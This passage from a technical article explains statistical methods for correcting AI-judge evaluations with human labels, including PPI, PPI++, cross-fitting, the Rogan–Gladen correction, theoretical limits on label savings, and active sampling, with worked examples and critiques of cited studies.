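|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 30 | – |
| Jina Turbo | 4.26 | 33 | under $5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 40 | $79 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 48 | $946 |

At these prices, Sonnet replaces 18 labelled queries at about $50 each, and an expert could probably label the four search results for a query for less. But judging 3,000 queries instead of 60,000 should give nearly the same precision for about $47, because the factor N/(n + N) falls only from 0.9995 to 0.990.

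Divekar and Majumder also conclude that 100 judged queries per labelled one are enough, but their measurements are inconsistent. In their comparison of pool sizes, Sonnet's standard error rises from 3.45 with 300 judged queries to 4.45 with 60,000, but they report 3.50 for that same setting in their comparison of costs. A larger pool cannot increase the variance at the best weight. These inconsistencies make the 21% reduction in the table less certain than it looks.

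They then used the method on a live Amazon shopping service in India, where many customers mix Hindi words in Latin script with English. A language model rewrote the queries in one of two ways. The plain rewrite translated Hindi and corrected errors. The contextual rewrite did the same but kept terms the catalogue uses, such as "kurti". Experts had two hours to label the results of 100 queries, and Sonnet judged another 8,400. The figures below count partial matches as irrelevant. The company shifted them to keep the true values confidential, so only the comparisons are informative.

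| Estimate, in % | Existing search | Plain rewrite | Contextual rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, K = 4 | 61.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Judge alone, K = 4 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| PPI, K = 4 | 55.3 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| PPI, K = 1 | 55.1 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

In an A/B test, in which different customers received different versions, daily sales rose by 4.07% with the plain rewrite and by 1.74% with the contextual one. Divekar and Majumder say this confirms their offline estimate, which does rank the two rewrites in the same order for K = 4.

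The test is weaker support for PPI than it first appears, because the ranking based on the 100 human labels alone was already correct for every K. The PPI estimates put the contextual rewrite slightly ahead for K = 1 and K = 2. The production estimates are given without standard errors. If queries varied as much as on ESCI, each estimate from 100 labels would have a standard error of about 2.4 points alone and 1.9 with Sonnet, so a gap of 0.9 points between the rewrites could easily be chance (using the same queries for both would make the comparison somewhat more precise). The estimates do support the conclusion that either rewrite beats the existing search, but the judge's scores alone also suggested this.

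### When estimating the weight costs precision

Angelopoulos and colleagues claim in the abstract of *PPI++* that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". The variance formula seems to support this, since the factor 1 − r² × N/(n + N) is never above one. If the judge is useless, r and the best weight are both zero, and the estimate is the average of the human labels.

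But the formula assumes the best weight, and the evaluator has only an estimate of it. With few labels, a useless judge's scores will correlate slightly with the human labels by chance, positively or negatively, so the estimated weight won't be zero and the scores will add noise. The guarantee that the scores won't make the estimate worse holds only in the limit of many labels, so evaluators who use a judge because they have few labels can't rely on it.

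In *No Free Lunch*, Pranav Mani and colleagues calculated how much this worsens the estimate for two ways of estimating the weight. The simpler one uses all n labels for both the weight and the estimate. In the other, cross-fitting, the evaluator splits the labels in half, uses each half to estimate the weight applied to the other, and averages the two results. Because no label influences the weight applied to it, the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased.

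For normally distributed labels and scores and an unlimited pool, the variance relative to that of the labels alone is

[m − (m − 2) × r²] / (m − 1)

where m is n in the simple version and n/2 with cross-fitting. The ratio is below one only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, exceeds 1/√(m − 2).

| Labels | Correlation needed, simple version | Correlation needed, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
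| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With 20 labels, cross-fitting and a judge with r = 0.2, the variance ratio is (10 − 8 × 0.04)/9, or 1.076, so the estimate is less precise than one from 19 human labels alone. With 200 labels, the same judge reduces the variance slightly, to a ratio of 0.97. Even a completely useless judge raises the variance by only 11% with 20 labels and cross-fitting, and by 1% with 200.

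For other distributions, Mani and colleagues derived an exact but longer formula. It implies that cross-fitted PPI++ is worse than the labels alone whenever the average squared error of the estimated covariance is larger than the squared covariance. The rule for normal data can underestimate how many labels are needed. On the protein data from the original PPI paper, where r is 0.81, the rule implies that cross-fitting should help from about 8 labels and the simple version from about 4. In the experiments, cross-fitting began to help at about 20 labels and the simple version at about 10.

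The savings from the judges on Arena and ESCI, apart from Jina Turbo, correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, far above the threshold for a few hundred labels. The threshold matters in practice when evaluators divide the labels, for instance to report results by language or topic. It also matters for stratified PPI. With 100 labels in ten groups, there are about ten labels for each weight, which requires a correlation of at least 0.35 within the group. This is harder to reach when evaluators form the groups from the judge's scores, because outputs in the same group have nearly the same score.

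In the simple version, the usual variance estimate treats the estimated weight as if it were the true one. Mani and colleagues prove that with an unlimited pool this variance estimate is lower than the one for labels alone, whatever the judge's quality, so the interval makes the estimate look more precise even when the judge has made it worse. On the protein data with 20 labels, the simple version's intervals contained the true value in only 87% of trials, less often than the wider intervals from cross-fitting or from labels alone.

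The simple version is also slightly biased. For a judge that answers yes or no, the general expression for the bias reduces to

lambda × (2 × share of outputs the judge approves − 1) / n

If the judge approves 80% of answers and lambda is 0.7, the estimate is on average 2.1 points too high with 20 labels and 0.2 points too high with 200. The standard error is several times larger than this bias in both cases.

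In the protein experiments, the simple version tended to have the smaller error, while cross-fitting gave the more reliable interval. With several hundred labels, the two versions give nearly the same results. An evaluator with very few labels can avoid this trade-off by taking the weight from an earlier, similar study, because the estimate is unbiased at any weight fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to start from what they already believe about the judge's accuracy. They found that PPI++ was the best method across a plausible range of accuracies with 50 labels, but that no method was best across the whole range with 20.

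### Training the judge on the labels that correct it

Cross-fitting also lets an evaluator use the same labels both to improve the judge and to correct it, which matters more when labels are scarce, such as when there are only 200. The improvement may be as simple as calibration, which means fitting a rule that converts each score into its expected gold label.

Simply using the same labels to fit a model and to measure its errors makes the interval too narrow, as Song and colleagues found with house prices. In the extreme case, a model is flexible enough to reproduce all 200 labels, so every residual is zero and the first term of the PPI variance disappears. With 10,000 scored outputs and a score standard deviation of 0.25, the interval then shrinks to 0.005 on either side of the estimate.

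One milder form that is easy to overlook is calibrating the judge's scores on the same labels used for the correction. Isotonic regression, a common calibration method, fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Its residuals on the data used to fit it always add up to zero, so the correction at full weight is also zero. Divekar and Majumder describe fitting such a calibration on their labelled queries and recommend it even with 30 of them. If the same queries then supply the correction, the residuals will understate the judge's errors on new queries.

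Cross-fitting separates the two uses without giving up either. With 200 labelled and 10,000 scored outputs, it could work as follows.

1. Divide the 200 labelled outputs at random into five parts of 40.
2. Set one part aside and fit the judge or its calibration on the other 160.
3. Use this fit to score the 40 outputs set aside and the 10,000 others. Average the scores of the 10,000 and add the average residual of the 40.
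4. Do the same for each of the other four parts, and average the five results.

Each round's fit excludes the 40 labels used to correct it. Relative to those labels, the fit is a fixed rule, like a judge trained elsewhere, so the two-line proof of unbiasedness applies. The average of the five unbiased estimates is also unbiased. Each label is used to train four of the fits and correct the fifth.

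The confidence interval needs more care because the five fits share most of their training labels, so the five estimates are not independent. Pooling the 200 residuals as if they came from a single fit is a reasonable approximation when the fits are nearly alike. That is plausible for a simple calibration but less so for a large model trained on 160 examples.

*No Free Lunch* credits this kind of method to Zrnic and Candès, who call it Cross-PPI. It has no adjustable weight, so a badly fitted proxy can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. Mani and colleagues expect that a version with an estimated weight would face the same threshold as PPI++.

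Refitting a calibration five times takes almost no computation, because the judge scores each output once and only the calibration rule changes. Retraining the judge instead takes five training runs and about 50,000 scores. If a person rewrites the judge's instructions after reading all 200 labelled answers, the instructions cannot be cross-fitted, because that person has seen every label. The evaluator needs to either set some labels aside for the correction before the rewriting starts or collect new ones afterwards.

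## Correcting a judge that gives only yes or no verdicts

Many AI judges give only a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe. When the gold label is also yes or no, evaluators can use a method from medical screening instead of PPI. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

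### From error rates to the true rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Let b be the true rate, the share of the model's answers that are correct. Then

acceptance rate = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, the sensitivity is 0.85 and the specificity is 0.75. The judge accepts 51 of the 60 correct answers and 10 of the 40 incorrect ones, so it reports 0.61. Solving the equation for b gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

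b = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.61 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60

The raw figure is nearly right here only because the 10 wrongly accepted answers almost cancel the 9 wrongly rejected ones. The same judge would accept 79% of answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and 43% from one that is right 30% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. This judge overrates models whose true rate is below 62.5% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the gap between any two models to 60% of its real size, so an improvement of five points looks like three.

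### How the errors grow

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies every error in the numerator.

Suppose the evaluator estimates the specificity in the example as 0.70 instead of 0.75. The corrected rate becomes 0.31/0.55, or 0.56, which is about four points too low. A weaker judge, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.60, would accept 52% of the same answers. If the evaluator again underestimates the specificity by 0.05, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.15, or 0.47, which is 13 points too low. At J = 0, the verdicts contain no information about the true rate, and the formula divides by zero.

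Lee and colleagues give the variance for large samples. If A is the acceptance rate over N outputs, and people have labelled n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers, it is

[A(1 − A)/N + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀] / J²

More verdicts reduce only the first term, so when N is large, most of the error comes from the other two, which depend on the human labels.

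The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that this formula and those for PPI give for a true rate of 0.60, with 200 random human labels and 10,000 verdicts. Using the 200 labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI at full weight | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
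| 0.80 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The 17.5 is only a rough guide, because the estimate of J would itself have a standard error of 0.07 around a value of 0.2. But it is large enough to show that the correction can make the estimate worse. That judge's uncorrected acceptance rate is 52%, eight points from the true rate, and the corrected rate would typically miss by more. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction reduces bias at every true rate once there are enough labels, which for a judge this weak means about 30. Bias is the average error over many studies, though, and the error in a single study also depends on the variance.

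### Why PPI++ needs fewer labels

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the same form as PPI++ and differs only in the weight it gives to the verdicts. Rogan–Gladen uses a weight of 1/J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. PPI uses a weight of 1, and PPI++ estimates the weight that minimizes the variance. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, the Rogan–Gladen weight is 1.67 and the PPI++ weight is 0.59.

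With an unlimited pool of verdicts, the best weight is r²/J, where r is the correlation between verdict and label. Rogan–Gladen therefore relies on the verdicts too heavily by a factor of 1/r², and the variances are

PPI++: Var(Y)/n × (1 − r²)

Rogan–Gladen: Var(Y)/n × (1 − r²)/r²

The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is below Var(Y)/n, the variance from the labels alone, only if r² is above one half, which takes a correlation of at least 0.71. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.60. With 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts, Rogan–Gladen is as precise as 111 labels alone, PPI at full weight as precise as 247, and PPI++ as precise as 311.

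*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI at full weight always has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also derives an estimator with the smallest variance that is possible in large samples without further assumptions. This efficient estimator replaces each verdict with the share of correct answers among the labelled outputs that received that verdict. In the example, 83.6% of accepted answers and 23.1% of rejected ones are correct, so the estimate is

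0.61 × 0.836 + 0.39 × 0.231 = 0.60

When the judge gives only two verdicts, PPI++ and maximum likelihood are both as precise as the efficient estimator in large samples. PPI++ uses a single weight, which amounts to fitting a straight line, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Maximum likelihood finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed counts most probable. If the judge gives ratings on a longer scale, quality may rise with the rating along a curve, which the efficient estimator can fit to be more precise than PPI++.

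The paper's simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 were labelled, and judges with sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI at full weight. For the weakest judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. All the corrected methods came close to the intended coverage, though Rogan–Gladen often exceeded it when there were few labels. With about 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also visibly biased.

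The same paper tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and a random tenth of them used as labels. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI at full weight, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are useless for a win rate because they cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The paper does not compare these widths with those from the labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so even the best methods do not seem to have reduced the number of labels needed.

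### Labels from a different model

The advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can use labeled answers from models other than the one being evaluated. It relies on the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers it rejects), which may stay the same when the proportion of correct answers changes.

Suppose the evaluator measures the example judge's error rates on a model with a true rate of 0.60, then uses the judge on a model with a true rate of 0.40. The judge accepts 49% of the second model's answers, and Rogan–Gladen gives the true rate, (0.49 − 0.25)/0.60 = 0.40. The efficient estimator, using the shares estimated on the first model, gives 0.49 × 0.836 + 0.51 × 0.231, or 0.53. This is 13 points too high because only 69% of the answers the judge accepts from the weaker model are correct, down from 83.6%. PPI at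 full weight gives 0.48, and PPI++ with the weight from the first model also gives 0.53.

Lee and colleagues choose Rogan–Gladen for this reason, although they acknowledge that it can have higher variance than some alternatives. They report that other corrections, including PPI, can be biased when the labelled outputs and the outputs under evaluation come from different distributions.

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplied the gold labels. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied them to both models.

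When two models share the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

estimated difference = (difference in acceptance rates) / J

The correction can enlarge the raw difference but never reverse its sign. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

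Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, with the same total number of labels divided between the two models, correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 missed the true value. The labels came from a single random split of the questions, so the miss may be partly due to chance.

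Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models before sharing error rates, but a reassuring result does not prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero under both judges. With Mistral Large, Rogan–Gladen still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6, when the two models were in fact within half a point of each other. The error in one model's estimate that results from borrowing another's error rates is

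[b × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − b) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here both rates were 0.06 lower for Gemma, whose true accuracy was 0.738, and Qwen's J was 0.52. These differences produce an error of about 5.5 points, which is too small to detect reliably with a few hundred labels but far larger than the gap between the models.

A comparison based on raw verdicts can also be accurate only because the judge's errors cancel. On law questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. But the judge accepted about 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's when only 33% and 31% were correct, so it overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points.

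### Reporting a corrected result

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the corrected rate with an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the verdicts and the human labels. Before computing the interval, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the counts behind the acceptance rate. This improves the interval in small samples. Without it, if a judge made no mistakes on 15 labelled incorrect answers, its specificity would appear to be known exactly.

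They also propose using a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers to choose how many of each to label. They show an improvement over labeling equal numbers of each, but a random sample can already be close to the best split. In the worked example, a random sample of 200 would contain about 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers. The best split is 111 and 89, which reduces the labels' contribution to the variance by about 1%. If evaluators use the judge's verdicts to find more incorrect answers and don't adjust for it, the sample will overrepresent rejected answers, making the sensitivity look lower than it is and the specificity higher.

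Fiedler adds that a report should give each model's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and state which models' outputs people labelled. If J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim, and warns against choosing an estimator because it gives the most favourable result.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

With few human labels, estimating the judge's error rates without constraints can give implausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, therefore use maximum likelihood but restrict the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 − specificity) to intervals.

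These limits can come from the human labels alone, without outside knowledge. Shen and colleagues treat every value of a rate as equally likely before seeing the labels, then use the labels to update that distribution and take its central 75% as the limits. If the judge accepts 102 of 120 labelled correct answers, the method constrains its sensitivity to between about 0.81 and 0.88. It then searches for the most probable true rate within the limits. The limits tighten as more labels arrive.

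Each 75% interval will miss the true error rate in roughly a quarter of studies, which can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for lower variance. They judge the result by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In their experiments, their method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the other methods that treat all outputs alike, including PPI. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates in each group had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the strongest competitor's. To match those best cases, the competing methods would need about 1.1 and 1.4 times as many labels. The gains were largest with few labels, when there is the most variance to remove.

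### When a judge can at best halve the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, under three assumptions, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than PPI++ at its best weight. An unbiased method can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − r²). The assumptions are that labels and verdicts are both yes or no, that the labelled outputs are a random sample, and that the estimator uses only labels and verdicts.

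The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator in a given statistical model. Three numbers (the true rate, sensitivity and specificity) completely describe a pair of yes/no variables. Dorner and colleagues calculated the bound for these three and found that it equals the variance of PPI++.

Their main theorem limits r² to at most one half, and therefore the label saving to at most a factor of two, when the judge's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than b, the true rate of the model it judges. If the task is to answer two-choice questions and the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, agreement is the judge's own accuracy, so the theorem applies to a new model that is at least as good as its judge.

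Dorner and colleagues prove this with calculus, but a shorter proof is close to their argument for graded scores. The verdict divides the outputs into two groups, accepted and rejected, and r² is the share of the label variance that this division removes. If a fraction m of a group is correct, the variance left within it is m(1 − m). The larger of m and 1 − m is at least one half, so their product is at least half the smaller one. The smaller one is also the lowest possible error rate for guessing labels in that group. Averaged over both groups, the remaining variance is therefore at least half the lowest possible error rate for guessing labels from the verdicts.

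That person could follow the judge and be wrong in a share 1 − agreement of cases, or ignore it, call every answer correct, and be wrong in a share 1 − b. Since agreement is no higher than b, ignoring the judge is at least as good. (Reversing the verdicts or calling every answer incorrect is no better when agreement and b are at least one half.) The remaining variance is thus at least (1 − b)/2. The total variance of the labels is b(1 − b), so

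1 − r² ≥ [(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

The label saving is at most a factor of 2b, where b is the fraction of answers the model gets right. It therefore never exceeds two, and it is at most 1.6 for a model that is right 80% of the time. If that model gives 80 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, a judge could reach 1.6 by rejecting all the incorrect answers and 20 of the correct ones. Every answer it accepted would then be correct, as would half of those it rejected.

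This limit also rules out a gain from Rogan–Gladen when the judge is no more accurate than the model and the labels are a random sample of that model's outputs, because Rogan–Gladen improves on the labels alone only if r² is above one half.

A judge can often agree with human labels without reducing the number of labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts a random 90% of its answers, the verdicts match the human labels on 82% of answers and the average verdict is unbiased, but r is zero, so the verdicts save no labels.

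Dorner and colleagues show that the limit on the saving drops to a factor of 1.125 if the model also correctly answers every two-choice question that the judge does. Whenever such a model is wrong, the judge has chosen the same wrong answer, so it marks all the model's mistakes as correct. Ranking such models by the raw verdicts would even reverse their order, because the best model disagrees with the judge most often.

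The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge's answers replaced the answer key. The greatest possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers with expert votes, the greatest possible saving with GPT-4 as the judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it.

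The bound is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. In general, it is 2 divided by the ratio of the judge's errors to the model's, so it rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many errors. Evaluators may have such a judge when they use a leading model to grade a cheap one for a commercial product, or when judging is easier than answering. A reference answer might make judging easier, since checking a solution against a correct one can take less skill than finding it, but the judge still has to agree with the gold labels more often than the model is right to raise the bound above two.

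Graded scores from the judge help only to a limited extent. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of two to PPI with graded scores, provided that the scores, once calibrated, are no better at predicting the labels than the model being evaluated is at its task. They tested this with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, replacing its yes or no verdicts with the probability it assigned to each answer. The saving rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem does not apply if the gold labels are also graded, such as ratings from 1 to 5, although disagreement between raters then sets a separate limit.

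The theorem also assumes that every output has the same chance of receiving a label. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger on some subjects, so separate estimates for each subject could save more labels. Dorner and colleagues found few such cases among the 57 subjects of MMLU. The possible saving exceeded a factor of two on no subject when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, and on six when Claude judged GPT-4. The theorem doesn't cover choosing which individual outputs people label, for instance those on which the judge is least sure.

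## Choosing which outputs people should label

Many AI judges give a probability or confidence with their verdict, so people could label the outputs that the judge is least sure about. Averaging these labels would give a biased estimate, because these outputs are usually worse than the rest. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, remove this bias by giving each output its own known probability of being labelled and dividing its residual by that probability.

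### Dividing the residual by its probability

In this section, N is the size of the whole scored pool and n is the number of outputs in it that the evaluator expects people to label. Each output has a labelling probability p, which may depend on the output and its score but not on its gold label. A random draw decides whether people label it. The estimate is the average, over all N outputs, of

S + (Y − S)/p if people labelled the output, and S if they did not

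Suppose an output has a residual of −0.5 and a labelling probability of 0.1. It adds −5 to its score one time in ten and nothing the other nine times, which averages to −0.5. For any output, the average correction is

p × (Y − S)/p + (1 − p) × 0 = Y − S

Adding S gives Y, so each output contributes its gold label on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however accurate the judge is, as long as p is above zero wherever the judge could be wrong. This is ordinary PPI when p is n/N for every output, and the general form of augmented inverse-probability weighting when p varies between outputs.

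The variance of the estimate is

{Var(Y) + E[(Y − S)² × (1/p − 1)]} / N

Var(Y) reflects the randomness in which outputs entered the pool. The other term comes from randomly choosing which of those outputs people label, and it is large when outputs with large residuals are unlikely to be chosen.

### Why the best probability follows the size of the error

Let e be the root mean squared residual that the evaluator should expect for an output before seeing its label. The budget fixes the average p at n/N, and the evaluator can only decide how to distribute it. An output adds e²/p to the variance term, and a small increase in p lowers this at a rate of e²/p². If that rate is higher for one output than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first reduces the total. No further move helps once e²/p² is the same for every output, which means that p is proportional to e:

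p = (n/N) × e / (average e)

With these probabilities, the average of e²/p is N/n times the square of the average e. With uniform sampling, it is N/n times the average of e². The factor by which the best rule reduces the labels needed is therefore

(average of e²) / (average of e)²

This is one if the judge's errors are equally large everywhere, and it grows as they become more uneven.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 answers, each either right or wrong. The judge gives 8,000 of them a 99% chance of being right and the other 2,000 a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. If these probabilities are the scores, the residuals average zero in each group, and their standard deviation, e, is about 0.1 in the 99% group and 0.5 in the 50% group. Across the pool, the average of e² is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058, and the average of e is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The factor is therefore 0.058/0.18²,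 or about 1.8.

Under the best rule, people label doubtful answers at five times the rate of confident ones. With a budget of 200 labels, they label about 89 of the 8,000 confident answers and 111 of the 2,000 doubtful ones. Each labelled residual has a weight of 90 for confident answers and 18 for doubtful ones. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for uniform sampling and 2.2 for the labels alone. Uniform sampling would need about 358 labels, or 1.8 times as many, to match that error. This ratio holds until people label about 36% of the pool, at which point they would be labelling every doubtful answer.

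In this example, 89.2% of the answers are right, and the judge's best guess is also right 89.2% of the time. Dorner and colleagues' twofold limit therefore applies to uniform sampling, which reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.7. The limit does not cover sampling with unequal probabilities, and the best choice of probabilities reduces the number by a factor of about three.

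The rule uses the squared residual, not its variance, so a constant error in the judge now adds noise. The number of outputs drawn averages 200 but typically differs from that by about 14, so the estimate counts a constant error too often or too rarely depending on the size of the draw. Calibrating the judge first removes most of this noise. Another remedy, from survey sampling, is to divide the sum of the weighted residuals by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples.

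The best probabilities also depend on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For a regression coefficient, Zrnic and Candès multiply the expected residual by a measure of how strongly the output influences the coefficient. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend the method to quantities defined over pairs or larger groups of outputs, such as the Gini index of inequality. The probabilities then depend on how much misjudging an output changes its average comparison with all the others. For example, if the target is the average gap in quality between two random outputs, misjudging a middling output matters little, because the error moves its score closer to some outputs' scores and further from others'.

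### Estimating where the judge is likely to err

The evaluator cannot know e in advance. When the gold label is a number, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on earlier labelled data, preferably data not used to train the proxy, to predict the size of the proxy's error. For yes or no labels, they set p in proportion to the probability that the proxy gives to the less likely answer.

In the example, that second rule would make a doubtful answer 50 times as likely to be labeled as a confident one, when the best ratio is five. By the variance formula, it would need about two thirds more labels than uniform sampling, even though the judge's probabilities are exactly right. The rule samples in proportion to the chance of an error, which is the expected squared residual of a yes or no verdict, but the best rule samples in proportion to the square root of that quantity.

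Zrnic and Candès average this rule with the uniform rule, mainly to keep any probability from falling close to zero. In the example, giving each rule half the weight lowers the ratio to 5.2, which is almost exactly the best ratio. Equal weights are also their default when they have no earlier data for choosing the mixture.

### Savings on surveys and proteins

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three fully labeled datasets, hiding most of the labels and averaging results over 1,000 simulated studies. They compared 90% confidence intervals across a range of label budgets and calculated how many fewer labels active sampling needed to reach the same width.

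| Quantity estimated | Reduction compared with labels alone | Reduction compared with uniform PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation of income to age in California, 2019 | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between a chemical modification of proteins and disordered structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

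The approval figures come from a Pew Research Center survey. The proxy was a model that predicted each person's answer from characteristics such as age, education and political affiliation. The income data come from the US Census Bureau, and the protein predictions come from AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Coverage was close to 90% throughout.

Most of the 85% reduction for Biden came from the proxy rather than from choosing whom to ask. PPI with uniform sampling would need only about a fifth of the labels, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 between prediction and answer. Party affiliation predicts approval of a candidate far better than current AI judges predict human votes. Choosing whom to label then reduced the remaining number by a quarter, a factor of 1.33. The gain for income was larger, probably in part because the rule could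 also favour people whose ages most influence the coefficient, an advantage that doesn't exist when estimating an average score.

### Deciding all at once or one at a time

These results come from the batch version, in which the proxy and the labelling probabilities stay fixed and the evaluator draws all the outputs to label at once. This suits an evaluator with a finished judge and a single round of human rating.

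In the sequential version, the evaluator goes through the pool one output at a time and can retrain the proxy as labels arrive. The estimate remains unbiased because each output's score and its probability of being labelled depend only on earlier labels. The confidence interval also requires the proxy and the labelling rule to stabilize as the study proceeds. Zrnic and Candès spread the labelling budget evenly over the study by lowering the probabilities when labelling is ahead of schedule and occasionally using leftover budget even when the proxy's uncertainty is low.

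A test of this version on the Pew survey started with a proxy trained on only 10 people and updated it after every 100 new answers. It needed about 30% fewer labels for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump than uniform sampling with the original proxy. Part of that reduction came from the improved proxy, so it overstates the value of choosing which people to label. Compared with active sampling that kept the original proxy, the reductions were about 40% and 45%. Together, these figures imply that active sampling with the poor, fixed proxy needed roughly 17% more labels than uniform sampling. A test on the census data that started with 100 labelled people implies about the same increase.

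### When the judge is confident and wrong

Active sampling does worse than uniform sampling when the proxy's uncertainty estimates poorly predict its actual errors. Most of the harm comes from outputs that the proxy scores wrongly with high confidence. These outputs have large residuals but are unlikely to be labelled, so the few that people do label receive very large weights.

In the example, suppose the judge's stated certainty is still 99% for 8,000 answers, but 10% of those answers are wrong instead of 1%. If the evaluator trusts the stated certainty and labels confident answers at a fifth of the rate of doubtful ones, the 200 labels are worth only about 161 uniformly sampled ones. The two sampling methods are equally precise when about 5% of the confident answers are wrong. The estimate remains unbiased in all these cases, but trusting an overconfident judge makes it less precise.

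With so few labels, the evaluator may not notice the problem. Even if the judge's 99% is correct, there is about a 41% chance that none of the 89 labelled confident answers is wrong. If none is wrong, the calculated interval omits this source of error and is about a quarter too narrow. Uniform sampling would label about 160 confident answers, which would lower the chance of finding no errors to about 20%. The intervals also rely on large samples, and rare errors with weights of 90 make the effective sample size much smaller than the number of labels.

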